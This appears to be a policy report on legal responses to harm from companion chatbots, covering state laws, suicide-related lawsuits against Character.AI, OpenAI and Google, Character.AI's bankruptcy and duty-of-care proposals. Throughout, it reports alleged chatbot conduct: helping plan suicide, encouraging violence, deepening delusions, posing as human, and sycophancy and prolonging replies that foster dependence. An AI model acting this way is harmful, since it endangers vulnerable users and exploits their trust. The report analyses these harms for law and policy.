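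A threshold based on user numbers puts the heaviest checks on the products that could harm the most people, and spares small developers some work. But it is a poor measure of the danger to each user, because a companion app with 50,000 devoted users could be riskier for them than a popular assistant. The Chinese draft partly solved this by also requiring an assessment at launch.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2, 2026, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act has also banned some AI practices, including harmful manipulation, since February 2025. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not specifically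 require a chatbot to respond to a suicidal user.

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services that let people share content or search the web. It can cover chatbots with either function, but may not cover private conversations with other chatbots. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help in some crises, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. It would do little about chatbots that make users dependent on them, because doing so is usually legal.

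### Do "this is an AI" notices work?

Lawmakers rely heavily on notices telling users that they are talking to an AI, but none of the trials described earlier tested whether repeating these notices helps. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Most users already know they are using AI. Participants in the French and British trials knew it too, and this did not prevent loneliness in one trial or signs of dependency in the other.

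Notices could matter more for the few people who do not know they are talking to a chatbot, or who have begun to doubt it, such as the man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot character. A label at the top of the screen may persuade him less than the character's claims to be alive. Connecticut requires companies to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice, which seems more useful than showing the notice more often.

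Connecticut also requires notices at least once an hour for minors and every three hours for adults, unless a written notice stays visible throughout. Morrison Foerster (2026) places this among the stricter state rules. But frequent notices may be easier to ignore, and a person who turned to a chatbot because they have nobody else might feel worse when reminded that nobody is there. That risk is plausible, but these trials don't show how common it is.

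Break reminders serve a different purpose, giving people a point at which to stop, and may work better. A company could test both kinds of message by randomly varying how often users see them, then comparing their chatbot use and wellbeing over several months. Until someone does, the choice of an hourly notice rests mostly on guesswork.

### The American laws compared

| Law | In force | AI disclosure | Crisis response | Limits on manipulative design | Risk assessment or testing before release |
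|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Yes, if users could be misled | Yes | No | No |
| Connecticut | January 2027 | Yes, if users could be misled | Yes, with a clinical standard for repeat referrals | No claims to be human; further limits for minors | No |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | For minors, including rewards and simulated emotional dependence | No |
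| Oregon | 2027 | Yes | Yes, with a clinical standard for continued risk | For minors | No |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | No separate notice, but no posing as human to minors | Left to the first law | For minors, twelve prohibited features | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | For minors | For minors, in addition to SB 243 | For minors | Risk assessment from July 2027; independent audits from 2029 |

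## Can lawsuits and consumer protection agencies fill the gap?

Lawsuits and consumer protection cases can fill part of the gap, because they rely on general laws that already applied when the first companion chatbots appeared. They have pressured companies to change their products. But the best-known cases have either settled or are still pending, so they have not established whether a chatbot company is legally responsible for a user's suicide.

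By September 2026, plaintiffs had filed at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, according to NPR's review of American court records (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, OPB, 2026). Many of the lawsuits involve children.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Most plaintiffs make several claims at once. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they typically allege a defective design and a failure to warn, and add that the company was negligent because it had a duty to build in reasonable safeguards. Some families also sue for wrongful death. State attorneys general rely more on laws against deceptive business practices. The details vary from state to state, but these are the usual requirements:

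| Claim | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. Many states also require proof that a safer design was practical. |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognize, did not warn them adequately, and could have prevented the injury with a warning. |
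| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury it could have foreseen. |
| Deceptive practices | The company said or left out something important in a way likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Private plaintiffs usually have to show a loss as well, but a state usually does not. |

Outside tests could help with the first claim. Someone suing a companion app could point out that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better in the same simulated crises, which suggests a safer design was possible. The app's maker would probably reply that a companion with a lasting persona is a different kind of product.

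A failure-to-warn claim is weaker if warnings don't change what users do. Xin, Shen and colleagues argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (2026) that a companion chatbot can gradually wear down a user's ability to decide freely, so a single disclosure is not enough. If they are right, a company could argue that a warning would have made no difference, and the plaintiff would have to rely more on claims about the chatbot's design.

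Causation is the hardest part of the first three claims. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so someone else's earlier wrong doesn't count as the legal cause of the death. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. A family has to prove that the chatbot probably caused this particular death, but not that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but the company can still argue that the person would have died anyway.

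### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and had done too little to protect children, and that one of the chatbots had drawn her son into a sexualized relationship. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

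The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. It compared them to dialogue in films and video games, which courts protect. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She found that the company had shown its chatbots resembled other expressive media in some ways, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model count as expression. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

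Another question was whether the app was a product, because strict liability for defects developed around physical goods. In a 1991 case, two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. Conway similarly let Garcia treat Character.AI as a product in her claims about features such as the lack of age checks, but not in her claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

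That line is easy to draw for an age check but hard to draw for how a chatbot talks. A character's declaration of love is expression, but it is also behavior the company chose to train and instruct its model to produce. Whether a plaintiff can sue over sycophancy or simulated affection may depend on which description a court accepts.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, but let most of the others continue, including claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying part of the technology. The ruling was important because it showed that such a case could survive the first attempt to end it. But at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

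In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia. Character.AI also settled with other families, including that of Juliana, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, says chatbots introduced Juliana to sexual conversations she had not sought. The terms were not public. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they meant that no jury would decide what caused the deaths and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling.

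### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. They allege that GPT-4o discouraged their son from turning to his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing.

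The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If true, this could be the most damaging allegation, because it would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about the danger. In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had loosened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death so that ChatGPT would keep talking in cases where it was previously supposed to refuse.

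OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It made several arguments:

- ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it.
- He had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from getting around its safeguards.
- His "misuse" of the product had contributed to any harm.
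- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, blocked the claims.

The hundred referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked and that it repeatedly detected a crisis but continued the conversation. The argument about misuse looks weaker, since product makers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring terms of use is easy to foresee. In the month the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

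The Raines' suit was still pending in September 2026. In February, a California court had coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). One judge can now handle the questions the cases share, so a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families. In the same post, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out facts. That's fair, since the public has seen only the messages each side chose to quote.

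### The suits that followed

Later cases involve more companies and more kinds of harm. In March 2026, relatives of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died by suicide the previous October at age 36, sued Google over his relationship with Gemini. They allege that the chatbot also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His case will test how much a company owes an adult who was already ill when the conversations began.

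Thirteen complaints were filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, including a class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, says one of its suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

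Courts also have not settled whether chatbot replies are protected speech. A widow suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Plaintiffs may find it easier to show that a company could foresee harm to a user who keeps mentioning suicide than harm to strangers.

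### Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model generates the replies. The company could argue that the model only rearranges what users and websites have written, but that argument is weak when the model generates a new message for one person. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

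The main 2026 ruling on Section 230 came in August, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction go ahead without deciding whether the law applied to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed will therefore usually have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal on Section 230 grounds.

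Mike Masnick objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early (Masnick and Beadon, *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt). Defending even a weak case is expensive, so the ruling may lead some companies to settle claims they would have won. However, longer cases could also help chatbot users in ways other than money, because courts can order companies to produce records that researchers lack.

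A jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). OpenAI could not easily make the same argument about someone attached to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT generates its own replies.

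Judges can often apply older rules to chatbots. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its former chatbot, Bard. The judge called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

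### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for damages

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after settling with the families. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

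Families' lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). A court filing mentions high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). But the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

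In early December, the company chose a buyer for the app, its brand and its AI models. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology, according to the company's post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the bids total just over $52 million, near the low end of the company's estimate of its debts. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

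Bankruptcy weakens injured people's claims. It automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral and the professionals who handle the case generally get paid first, and people with injury claims share what is left with other ordinary creditors. For example, if $30 million were left and ordinary creditors were owed $90 million, a family that had won $3 million would receive $1 million.

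The buyer may also escape the old claims. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The app could therefore continue under a new owner who owes nothing to the people it had already harmed. But such sales leave more money for creditors, because buyers pay more for a business without old debts.

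State governments have more room to act, because bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing its safety laws, although it limits the state's ability to collect money. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had already sued Character.AI. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a bipartisan group of states told the court they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of the nine in the standard contract the company offered to bidders in November. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, which addresses at least one concern.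 The judge could still add conditions when approving the sale.

The case exposes a general weakness in relying on damages, which is that a company can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a startup worth $50 million has a chatbot with a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected harm is $50 million, but the startup's expected loss is only $5 million because it would go bankrupt first. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. Damages are more likely to influence OpenAI or Google than a small companion app, yet companion apps did worst in outside tests. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between expected harm and expected loss, and so would making richer partners share the liability, as Garcia tried to do with Google.

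### Consumer protection and privacy agencies

Agencies and attorneys general can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix describe the states' main charge as a mismatch between what OpenAI said about safety and what its products did. The attorneys general cite, among other things, the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

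Florida brought a similar case in June, and a federal judge later returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore hear much the same claims and rule differently.

A state can win a deception claim by proving that OpenAI misled parents about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest problem in the families' cases. But these laws punish companies whose products don't match their promises, so a company could reduce its risk by promising less. A company that never advertised its companion app as safe for teenagers would be harder to sue on this basis, even if the app was more dangerous.

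The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a national consumer protection agency for chatbots. It can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. To prove a practice unfair, it must show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This standard could cover an affectionate chatbot that made no false promises, but the FTC would need good evidence of injury.

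In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from engagement. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so it wasn't accusing any of them of breaking the law. Through such orders, it can obtain internal records that outside researchers never see.

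The FTC's 2026 investigation is closer to enforcement. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation may cover much more than users' wellbeing. Even if the FTC wins a case, the company might not pay much at first, because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless it also broke a specific rule or order. But a settlement with the FTC can impose duties for up to 20 years, which private settlements rarely do.

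Italy acted earlier, using privacy law. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, its data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, the authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, did not properly explain that use, and had no effective age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors.

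The Italian case shows that a regulator can restrict a chatbot within weeks if it already has the power, although the fine took another two years. But the violations concerned data and age checks, so a companion app could correct all of them and still encourage adults to depend on it.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would turn some of these uncertain legal theories into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would define AI systems as products, settling nationwide the question that Judge Conway answered only in part. People could sue a developer over an unreasonable design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

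A company that used another developer's model could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. This could apply to companion app makers that retrain a model or give it a new persona. Developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up their rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

Even under the bill, families would still have to prove causation. Congress also can't override the First Amendment by calling something a product, so some claims could fail if courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. Fear of lawsuits might also push companies to have chatbots offer little more than a hotline number, a response that passes a test without helping the user.

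### Whether courts adapt faster than legislatures

Garcia's case supports the view that courts can adapt quickly. Judge Conway ruled seven months after the suit began, and nearly six months before New York's first companion chatbot law took effect. Judges don't need to define "companion chatbot" in advance, because they can ask whether the product in the case was unreasonably dangerous to the user. They can ask the same question about newer models, whatever their features.

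Lawsuits also seem to change products before any judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. The suit may not have been the reason, since the company also faced bad publicity and possible legislation. But lawsuits create publicity, and legislators noticed these cases too.

In the Raines' case, however, California enacted a law named after Adam before any court had decided whether OpenAI was responsible for his death. A court has to determine what caused a particular death, but legislators could act on the general danger without doing so. Lawsuits also start only after someone has been hurt, and a settlement can end a case before it produces a rule for everyone else. The newer chatbot laws that let people sue could therefore be useful even if few families sue, because they specify in advance what companies must do.

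Courts are also poorly suited to harms that are small but common. In the deactivation experiment, two weeks without AI assistants made people only slightly less lonely on average. An effect of that size could matter a great deal across a hundred million users, but hardly any could prove that a chatbot had made them lonelier, and few lawyers would take the case. A lawsuit over a death can lead a company to improve its crisis responses, but it gives the company little reason to make everyday conversations easier to leave.

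## What would a legal duty of care require?

A legal duty of care would require a chatbot company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it could foresee, but the law would not list every step in advance. Negligence law may already impose such a duty, but courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots, and they usually consider it only after someone has been hurt. The main proposals would write the duty into a statute, and some would let a regulator enforce it before anyone is hurt.

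### Duty, breach, causation and foreseeability

Suppose a companion chatbot detects a user's suicidal messages but carries on the conversation without suggesting help, and the user dies. A court deciding whether the company was negligent would consider:

- *Duty*: Did the company owe this user any care? Businesses generally owe care to their customers, but courts have hesitated to make anyone responsible for preventing a suicide.
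- *Breach*: Did the company do less than a reasonably careful company would have done?
- *Causation*: Would the user probably have lived if the company had taken more care?
- *Foreseeability*: Could a careful company have expected this kind of harm, even if it could not have expected this particular death?

Harm becomes more foreseeable as evidence accumulates. Since OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many of its users were suicidal, a large chatbot company can hardly claim that it didn't expect to have such users. Refusing to look for the evidence is not a defense either, because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew.

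A statute can establish that the duty exists, so that each family that sues doesn't have to argue the point. If a regulator enforces the duty, the statute can also let it act without proving that the company caused a particular injury, as long as it shows that the company failed to take reasonable steps. This would help most with small, common harms, which lawsuits handle badly.

Brandie Nonnecke points out in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026) that Congress has already added preventive duties to ordinary liability in its laws on motor vehicles and consumer products. Nonnecke is head of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a similar law for chatbots.

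### How courts judge reasonable care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

The following example applies this to a chatbot, using invented numbers. Suppose 10 million people use the chatbot and its bad responses to users in crisis cause 20 serious injuries a year. If a court values each injury at $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The company is considering three safeguards.

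| Safeguard | Burden per year | Injuries prevented per year | Harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for warning signs across a whole conversation | $10 million | 12 | $60 million | Yes |
| Staff who review every conversation the software flags | $50 million more | 4 more | $20 million more | No |
| Ending every conversation that mentions suicide, instead of using the software | $1 million for the company and $80 million in lost help for users | 10 | $50 million | No |

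The test doesn't require the staff, because they would add $50 million in costs to prevent another $20 million of harm. The software and the staff together would prevent $80 million of harm for $60 million, but the software alone would prevent $60 million of it for $10 million. In the third row, almost all of the burden falls on distressed users who lose a conversation that was helping them. A court that counted only the company's own costs would wrongly conclude that the company had to end those conversations.

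Nobody knows the real numbers, but a company can sometimes decide without them. At $5 million per injury, the software is worth its cost if it prevents more than two injuries a year, so a company that can't tell whether it would prevent three or twelve should still install it. When the evidence for a safeguard is weak, leaving it out is easier to justify if it costs a lot.

The test is harder to apply to loneliness or emotional reliance. If the chatbot made each of its 10 million users slightly lonelier, and each valued the loss at $10 a year, the total would also be $100 million. But nobody would sue over $10, and a court might not count ordinary loneliness as an injury.

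The test may also require less of a small company. If a company had 100,000 users and the same risk per user, the software would prevent only $600,000 of harm a year, so the company would not have to spend $10 million on it. It would have to rent similar software if that were available for $100,000. Nonnecke tells critics that courts are unlikely to hold startups to the same standard as the largest companies. This is less reassuring for users of small companion apps, because those apps did worst in outside tests.

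Juries rarely do these calculations. They decide whether the company acted as a careful company would, often considering what the rest of the industry does. But Hand ruled in a 1932 case that following industry practice is not always enough. Tugboats without working radios had lost their barges in a storm that a weather report would have warned them about. Although few tug owners supplied radios, Hand held this one responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could not defend a poor crisis protocol just by showing that its rivals' protocols were no better. Connecticut's law leaves more room for that defense because it accepts measures that meet industry standards.

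### The main proposals

The proposals differ in whom they protect and how much they leave to judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. In the US Senate, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, are sponsoring the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026).

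Two academic proposals would cover adults. Fraser and colleagues want a general duty toward everyone who uses a companion chatbot. Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, would interpret existing European law as imposing a duty, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026). Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on November 25, 2026, which covers AI services as well as social media and games, as Children of the Digital Age reports in *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

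| Proposal or law | Whom it protects | What counts as harm | Who enforces it | What shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Minors | Reasonably foreseeable harm | Courts | Safety evaluations with published results |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Minors, plus any user who suffers an actual injury | Listed harms, including emotional dependency | State attorney general and injured people | More than following industry norms |
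| SAFE KIDS Act | Anyone the company has not verified as an adult | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, among others | Federal Trade Commission | Risk assessments, listed safeguards and yearly audits |
| Fraser and colleagues | All users of companion chatbots | Any foreseeable harm | Left open | More than completing a checklist |
| Wu | Users in serious need | Harm from the relationship, including dependency | Existing EU law | Left mainly to existing safety standards |
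| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | All users, with extra duties toward minors | Seriously harmful material and conduct | eSafety Commissioner, with a route for injured people to sue | Reasonable steps to reduce risks |

Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't trust voluntary safeguards, noting that large AI companies had kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It argues that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to catch and fix the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is optimistic, because OpenAI already had tests for users under 18. It might have known that the chatbot referred about three-quarters of the users who needed crisis help, and considered that reasonable. In that case, a duty would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI expected a court or regulator to find that rate unreasonable.

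The SAFE KIDS Act comes close to imposing a duty of care, though no clause uses that name. Before offering a chatbot to children, a company would have to take measures that "reasonably mitigate any child safety risk", which the bill defines as any reasonably foreseeable risk of the listed harms. The summary from Senator Curtis's office, *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), describes this as mitigating "identified" risks. A company that overlooked an obvious danger might escape responsibility under the summary's wording, but should not under the bill's.

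The bill is weaker on emotional reliance. A company would violate that provision only if it knowingly or recklessly offered children a chatbot that encouraged inappropriate dependence, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

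Other federal bills range from imposing a broad duty to banning specific features. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would make social media companies "exercise reasonable care" in designing features that tend to addict teenagers (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). Nonnecke says a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care on chatbot companies too. Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act would ban particular features for minors, such as typing bubbles and avatars (IANS, *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors*, 2026). Regulators can easily check whether a chatbot has a banned feature, but companies can easily get around the ban by switching to features the bill doesn't mention.

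The Future of Life Institute's bill goes furthest by combining a duty of reasonable care toward minors with strict liability, which makes the company liable for any actual injury the chatbot causes to any user, even if the company took all reasonable care and no safer design existed. In the earlier example, a company that installed the software would still cause eight injuries a year, or $40 million of harm. The injured people would bear that loss under a duty of care, but the company would pay for it under strict liability.

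The company would have good reason to install the software under either rule. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what was reasonable, but it would also give the company more reason to turn distressed users away, because serving any of them could lead to an expensive claim no matter how carefully the company had designed the chatbot.

A duty limited to minors is easier to pass but leaves out many of the people at risk. The trials that found more loneliness and the one that found signs of dependency all studied adults. A model bill backed by the privacy group EPIC would also protect adults, and legislators have introduced it in several states. The SAFE KIDS Act would cover some adults indirectly, because companies would have to treat users as children until verifying that they were adults.

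Wu's approach depends on need rather than age. He says EU law deals poorly with "emergent vulnerability", meaning vulnerability that develops while someone uses the product. A person might start using a companion app in good health and become dependent on it after a bereavement. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, 2027) also identifies emergent vulnerabilities as a gap in the law. But the company has to notice when a user becomes vulnerable, which may require closer monitoring of private conversations.

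Wu would place the duty mainly on the company that operates the app, because companion chatbots often run on another developer's model. The Future of Life Institute's bill also requires developers to give operators the documentation and tools they need to protect users. This requirement could help in cases like that of Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic's fix protected only users of its own chatbot.

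### Loyalty to the user

A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from exploiting users' trust for its own benefit. A duty of care might miss some of this behavior because it only requires the company to avoid causing harm. Doctors and lawyers owe both duties to the people they serve. The American law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect sensitive information and invite people's trust should have similar obligations, as "information fiduciaries". He developed the idea with online platforms in mind, but it applies at least as well to chatbots that remember personal details, such as a user's divorce.

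De Freitas and colleagues tested a "one more thing" reply that kept people talking only a little longer, so most of them could not prove harm under a duty of care. Under a duty of loyalty, a court would instead consider whether the company had put its interest in a longer conversation above the user's wish to leave.

Frei and Sparzynski (2025) report in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* that Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has suggested a duty of loyalty for AI companion companies. This duty would require them to detect emergencies, respond appropriately and prevent harmful dependency. A North Carolina bill, SB 624, has similar requirements. Most of these concern care more than loyalty. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closer to loyalty by requiring companies to put minors' safety before engagement and revenue. It also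 bars them from optimizing a chatbot for minors to be agreeable or to prolong sessions.

A broad duty of loyalty would be hard to apply. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't also be loyal to its users if it profits from keeping them engaged. A company might also have to decide whether a lonely adult would be better off without a chatbot companion they enjoy, and many adults would resent a company making that decision for them. Rules against particular conflicts of interest, such as training a chatbot to prolong conversations, avoid much of this difficulty.

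### How Britain's general duty became a list

In 2019, the British government proposed a duty of care for online platforms. Lorna Woods and William Perrin had earlier suggested modeling one on the general duty that British employers owe under a 1974 workplace safety law. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, instead imposes many separate duties on illegal content and on listed kinds of material that can harm children. The government had dropped its planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults after objections about free speech. The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows the recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding duty.

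Fraser and colleagues attribute this change to pressure for certainty and against open-ended liability, and call the result "risk regulation by another name". They are right that a company has little legal reason to look for a harm that no code mentions. This is a serious weakness for chatbots, since Parliament wrote the act mainly with other services in mind. But Ofcom can enforce a list of measures more easily than a general duty, because it can show that a company skipped a measure and doesn't first have to argue about what was reasonable.

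Australia's duty has also become more specific. In May 2026, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* described the duty as "broad based" and applied it to many generative AI services, including chatbots. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, the draft law released in September concentrated on serious harmful content, such as child exploitation and pro-terror material, with additional protections for children against risky design features. A critique from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, called the draft's protections narrow.

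The lower house later added chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of human relationships, as Telecompaper reports in *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Legislators apparently did not expect the general wording to cover this harm, and they added it only for children. The new duty may therefore do little for adults who become dependent on a chatbot.

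Canada's Bill C-34 would give chatbot companies both a "duty to act responsibly" and specific obligations on crises and named harmful behaviors, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill was still at an early stage in June.

### Uncertainty and unlimited liability

Companies can fairly object that a duty of reasonable care is vague, because they may learn what it required only after losing a case. Fathom considers reasonable care a promising way to govern AI but warns that it could hamper innovation without making society much safer. ITIF, an American technology think tank, prefers specific tools that parents can adjust.

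The same vagueness helps a duty cover products developed after it was drafted. A duty to take reasonable care would apply to new features immediately, unlike a definition based on how companies market their chatbots. British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" since 1974, so businesses can operate under a general standard. Regulators can also publish guidance and update it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Fraser and colleagues want regulators and companies to develop that guidance together.

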